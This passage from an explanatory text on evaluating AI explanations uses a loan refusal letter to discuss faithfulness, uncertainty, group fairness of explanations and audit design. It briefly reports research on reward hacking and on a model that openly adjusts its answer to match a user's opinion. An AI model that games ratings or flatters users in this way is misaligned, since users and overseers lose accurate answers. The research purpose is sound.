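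The full report on this mistake fills about a page, with six renamings, three rejected theories and the results for each. A one-sentence version, "the model relied on the names instead of the arithmetic," is much easier to read. But someone who read only that sentence might expect "max" alone to cause the mistake, even though the model answered correctly about 93% of the time when the agent renamed only "min". Giving the short version first, with the full report available, works well here because a programmer who needs the exceptions can open the report.

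A simple reason can also hide a near-even decision. "High debt relative to income" gives no sign that 42 of the lender's 100 models approved the loan. The lender can disclose the split in one more sentence, but that sentence has to be in the letter itself, because an applicant who doesn't know the decision was close has no reason to ask for details.

Layering can make overconfidence worse. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who saw an explanation opened less of the evidence. People read a short explanation partly to save themselves the work of checking. The lender can reduce this problem by printing the figures it used in the short explanation. An applicant who reads "repayments of 650 euros" but pays 400 can then spot the error without opening the evidence.

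Open querying creates another real conflict. Suppose the lender's model uses the purpose of the loan, which the lender does not verify. An applicant finds that changing "holiday" to "home repairs" raises the score from 0.58 to 0.61, and tells others. The same tool would let a woman discover that the model lowers her score because of her sex, and changing the order of presentation cannot allow one use and prevent the other. The lender could verify the purpose, which costs money, or drop it, which may make the model less accurate. It could also allow only an auditor to run queries, but applicants would then depend on the auditor to look for the right fault.

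Layering also assumes that people will ask for more detail. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowdworkers with investment experience what makes a good explanation. For help with a decision, the experts rated the ability to ask follow-up questions at 4.29 out of 5, and the crowdworkers at 3.81. Across all uses, the crowdworkers gave a higher rating than the experts did to getting an explanation already suited to their needs (3.88 versus 3.14). A lender that offers detail on request should therefore count how many applicants request it.

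### Why one overall score misleads

Liao and colleagues asked participants to rate twelve criteria in several situations, such as improving a model, making a decision with its help, or auditing it. Experts' priorities varied with the situation but not noticeably with the subject (loans, hiring, medicine, investment or reoffending). The table gives four of the average ratings from both groups combined.

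| Criterion | Making a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Stating uncertainty | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Answering follow-up questions | 4.06 | 3.93 |

They suggest using such ratings as weights. An evaluator would score an explanation method on each criterion, multiply each score by that criterion's weight and add up the results to see which situations the method suits. They also warn that their samples were small and that opinions may not match behaviour.

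Even with perfect weights, a sum lets one strength make up for an unrelated failure. Suppose a letter with a false reason scores 0 out of 10 for faithfulness and 9 on the other three criteria, while an honest but dull letter scores 6 on all four. With the weights for making a decision, the weighted average of the false letter is

9 × (4.31 + 4.07 + 4.06) / (4.22 + 4.31 + 4.07 + 4.06) = 6.7.

The false letter scores higher than the honest one, which averages 6.0. The false letter also scores higher with the auditing weights, at 6.4, because people rated nearly everything as important, so the weights hardly differ. A minimum score for each criterion would rule out the false letter.

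The survey has a more basic gap for loan applicants, because none of its situations involves contesting a decision. The crowdworkers also answered as users of an investment tool, not as people a system had turned down.

In 2025, twenty researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to design reusable evaluations. Their report, *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), includes a review by Timo Speith that found nearly 250 proposed properties of explanations, many of them overlapping, in 160 publications. The group concluded that an explanation can rarely do as well as possible on every criterion at once, so evaluators have to set priorities for each use.

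Some of the group's advice applies directly to the refusal letter. Evaluators should check that an explanation is technically correct before they test it on people. They should compare how well people think they understand it with how well they actually do. They should also analyse each comprehension question separately instead of adding up the scores, because questions differ in difficulty and people may fail different ones.

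In one of several experiments the group sketched, nurses choose which patient gets the last intensive care bed, first alone and then with an AI's ranking. Some see only the ranking, and others also see one of two kinds of explanation. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the researchers report the nurses' results separately for right and wrong rankings. This would show whether an explanation helps nurses reject bad advice or only makes them follow all advice more often.

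Stumpf and colleagues did not run these experiments, and some of their choices are debatable. For audits, they list the auditor's trust in the system among the most important measures. But an auditor who trusts a system may examine it less closely, so high trust is a doubtful sign of a good audit.

### Whether explanations serve all groups equally

An explanation method can work well on average and badly for some of the people who depend on it. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this with fidelity. In its simplest form, this is the share of cases in which the simple model behind an explanation gives the same prediction as the model it explains. Their main measure is

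largest gap = average fidelity − fidelity for the worst-served group.

Suppose a lender explains 1,000 decisions, and the explanations have a fidelity of 96% for 900 salaried applicants and 76% for 100 self-employed ones. The average fidelity is high, at 94%, but fidelity for the self-employed applicants is 18 percentage points below that average.

Balagopalan and colleagues found gaps of this size in real data. When LIME explained a neural network that predicted who would pass the US bar exam, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below average. For a neural network that predicted income, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes. The gaps were much smaller for simpler models, and the smallest group did not always have the lowest fidelity.

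SHAP had no gap when it used every input, because its contributions add up to the model's output by design. Using fewer inputs created gaps for SHAP and widened LIME's. A letter with one or two reasons simplifies in a similar way, so making explanations easier to read may make them less faithful for some groups than for others. Retraining LIME's simple models on the cases they had got wrong reduced the gaps on three of four datasets but did not remove them.

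*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) proposes a similar comparison for stability, which is whether similar people get similar explanations. It treats a difference in explanation length between groups as less of a concern, since one group's decisions may need more explaining.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. Both are approved, but one explanation puts more weight on debt and the other on income. Popoola and Sheppard want explanations to be the same whatever a person's group. It is reasonable to demand this of the model, but risky to demand it of the explanation alone. If the model does treat debt differently by group, making the explanations match would hide the evidence of bias.

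They also argue that all groups should be equally able to understand explanations and act on them, and note that no existing metric measures this. An evaluator can at least report the results of comprehension and error-finding tests separately for each group.

### When a test becomes a training target

A lender could use one of these tests to train the system that writes its letters. The system would then get better at the test, but its explanations may not improve.

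Developers already train language models to write answers that get high scores from a second model, which has learned to predict people's ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes an answer's true quality, u, from its predicted rating, r̂. Training raises r̂, but u may not rise with it. This failure, called reward hacking, can make answers wordy or exaggerated in style. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the ratings reflect what people approve of, which may not be what benefits them.

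*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) examines how this kind of training affects a model's written reasoning. Explanations are especially prone to the problem because raters can't see whether they are faithful. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors, so training on ratings could reward length and a confident tone.

Hase and Potts reward explanations that help an observer predict the model instead of explanations that people like. Their method, counterfactual simulation training, works as follows:

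1. The researchers add a hint to a question, such as the user's opinion or a fake answer key, and keep a version without the hint.
2. The model answers both versions, writing out its reasoning first.
3. Another model, the simulator, reads the hinted question with the reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the version without the hint.
4. If the simulator is right, the reasoning becomes a good example. If it is wrong, the reasoning becomes a bad example, and an untrained copy of the model tries to rewrite it so that the simulator succeeds.
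5. Training makes reasoning like the good examples more likely and reasoning like the bad examples less likely.

The reasoning therefore has to admit a hint that changed the answer without blaming one that did not. To measure both, they use

G-mean = √(recall × specificity),

where recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. Reasoning that always blamed the hint would have perfect recall but a specificity of zero, so its G-mean would be zero.

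On exam questions, training raised the G-mean of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points. On a set of logic questions, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of uninfluenced cases. Prompting a model to be faithful helped much less. The training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

The training does not stop a model from following hints. In one example, a user asked whether a woman was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and suggested that she was not. After training, the model reasoned that most people would call it wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. A user could at least learn why by reading the reasoning, but not from the answer alone.

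The method has other limits. When the researchers replaced hints with related questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. The explanations produced this gain in two of four datasets, while in the other two the model's answers had become easier to predict. The G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% for hints against an answer, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of one. Hase and Potts trained separate models for hints and related questions, and found no transfer between the two.

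They also had to limit the reward for reasoning that revealed an influence the simulator would otherwise have missed. If the reward was too large, the model could start following hints more often, because it could earn the reward only when a hint had influenced it.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of reports like the one about "max" and "min", then tested them on less artificial cases by asking why they had given certain answers. In one test, users added their own opinion to a question about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. The trained version of Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed its answer, and in 82% of the cases where it had not. This explanation is uninformative, because the model gives it almost regardless of the cause. A much larger model did better, at 61% and 31%.

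On other odd behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Training worked better when the models only had to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular change would alter their behaviour. This skill carried over to planted hints and to prompts from a different source. But a loan applicant would have to know which change to ask about.

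*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies similar feedback to explanations of the models that predict people's ratings and reports more faithful explanations. A lender that trains its letter-writing system in any of these ways should judge the letters by a test it did not use in training, preferably one with human readers.

### Two letters compared

The evaluation below is an illustration with invented results, not an established standard. It compares the original refusal letter with this new version:

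> We have refused your application. Your score was 0.58, and we approve applications that score 0.60 or more. We also tried 100 equally accurate models, and with 42 of them we would have approved your loan. High debt relative to income lowered your score, and your short time in your current job may have lowered it too. We used monthly repayments of 650 euros, a monthly income of 2,400 euros and eight months in your current job. If you send us proof that a figure is wrong, we will run your application again. We would have approved the loan with repayments of 450 euros or less and everything else unchanged. This is one change that would have been enough, but it does not show which factor counted most. For 30 days, you can test other changes on our website. You can also send us facts that our model does not use, such as a new job contract, and a member of staff who can change the decision will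 read them.

An auditor prepares both kinds of letter for 200 past refusals and recruits 400 people without technical training, half for each kind. The auditor checks faithfulness first, because there is no point in testing whether people understand a false reason.

| Criterion and question | Test | Evidence of failure | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: do the reasons match what lowered the score? | Change the stated inputs and rerun the model | The score barely moves, or a promised approval does not happen | Whether a cause that nobody varied also mattered |
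| Uncertainty: can readers tell a close decision from a clear one? | Ask how many of the 100 models approved, for close and clear refusals | Both kinds of refusal get the same wording, or readers give the wrong number | Whether this applicant would have repaid |
| Contestability: can readers find and prove an error? | Give readers a sheet of true details, plant errors in some records and submit the proof to the lender | Readers miss errors or challenge sound refusals, or the lender ignores the proof | How many real applicants would take the trouble |
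| Comprehension: do readers draw only the conclusions the letter supports? | Ask about several changes, including some the letter does not settle | Readers invent answers | How a worried applicant would read the letter at home |

The auditor sets the limits before seeing any results, so that the lender can't argue for easier ones afterwards. Suppose the results are these:

| Result | Limit | Original letter | New letter |
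|---|---|---|---|
| Letters whose claims held up when the auditor reran the model | At least 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Readers who knew how many models approved | At least 70% | 0% | 78% |
| Readers who found an outdated repayment | At least 60% | 3% | 71% |
| Readers who challenged a sound refusal | At most 15% | 4% | 11% |
| Readers who recognised that the letter does not settle whether a higher income would have been enough | At least 60% | 24% | 52% |
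| Readers who called the letter clear | None | 88% | 76% |

A satisfaction survey would have favoured the original letter, which fails three of the five limits. The new letter is much better but still fails one, so the lender should revise it rather than let the good results make up for the bad one. The lender could add a sentence telling applicants to check on the website whether a higher income would be enough. The auditor would then need new readers, since the first ones have already seen the questions.

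The averages also need breaking down by group. Suppose 40 of the new letter's 200 readers learned its language as adults. Sixteen of them (40%) found the outdated repayment, compared with 126 of the other 160 (79%). The letter meets the 60% limit overall but not for this group. With only 40 people, the 40% could be off by about 15 points either way, but even 55% would be too low. The lender could translate the letter or offer to go through the figures by phone, then test whether either change helps these readers find the error.
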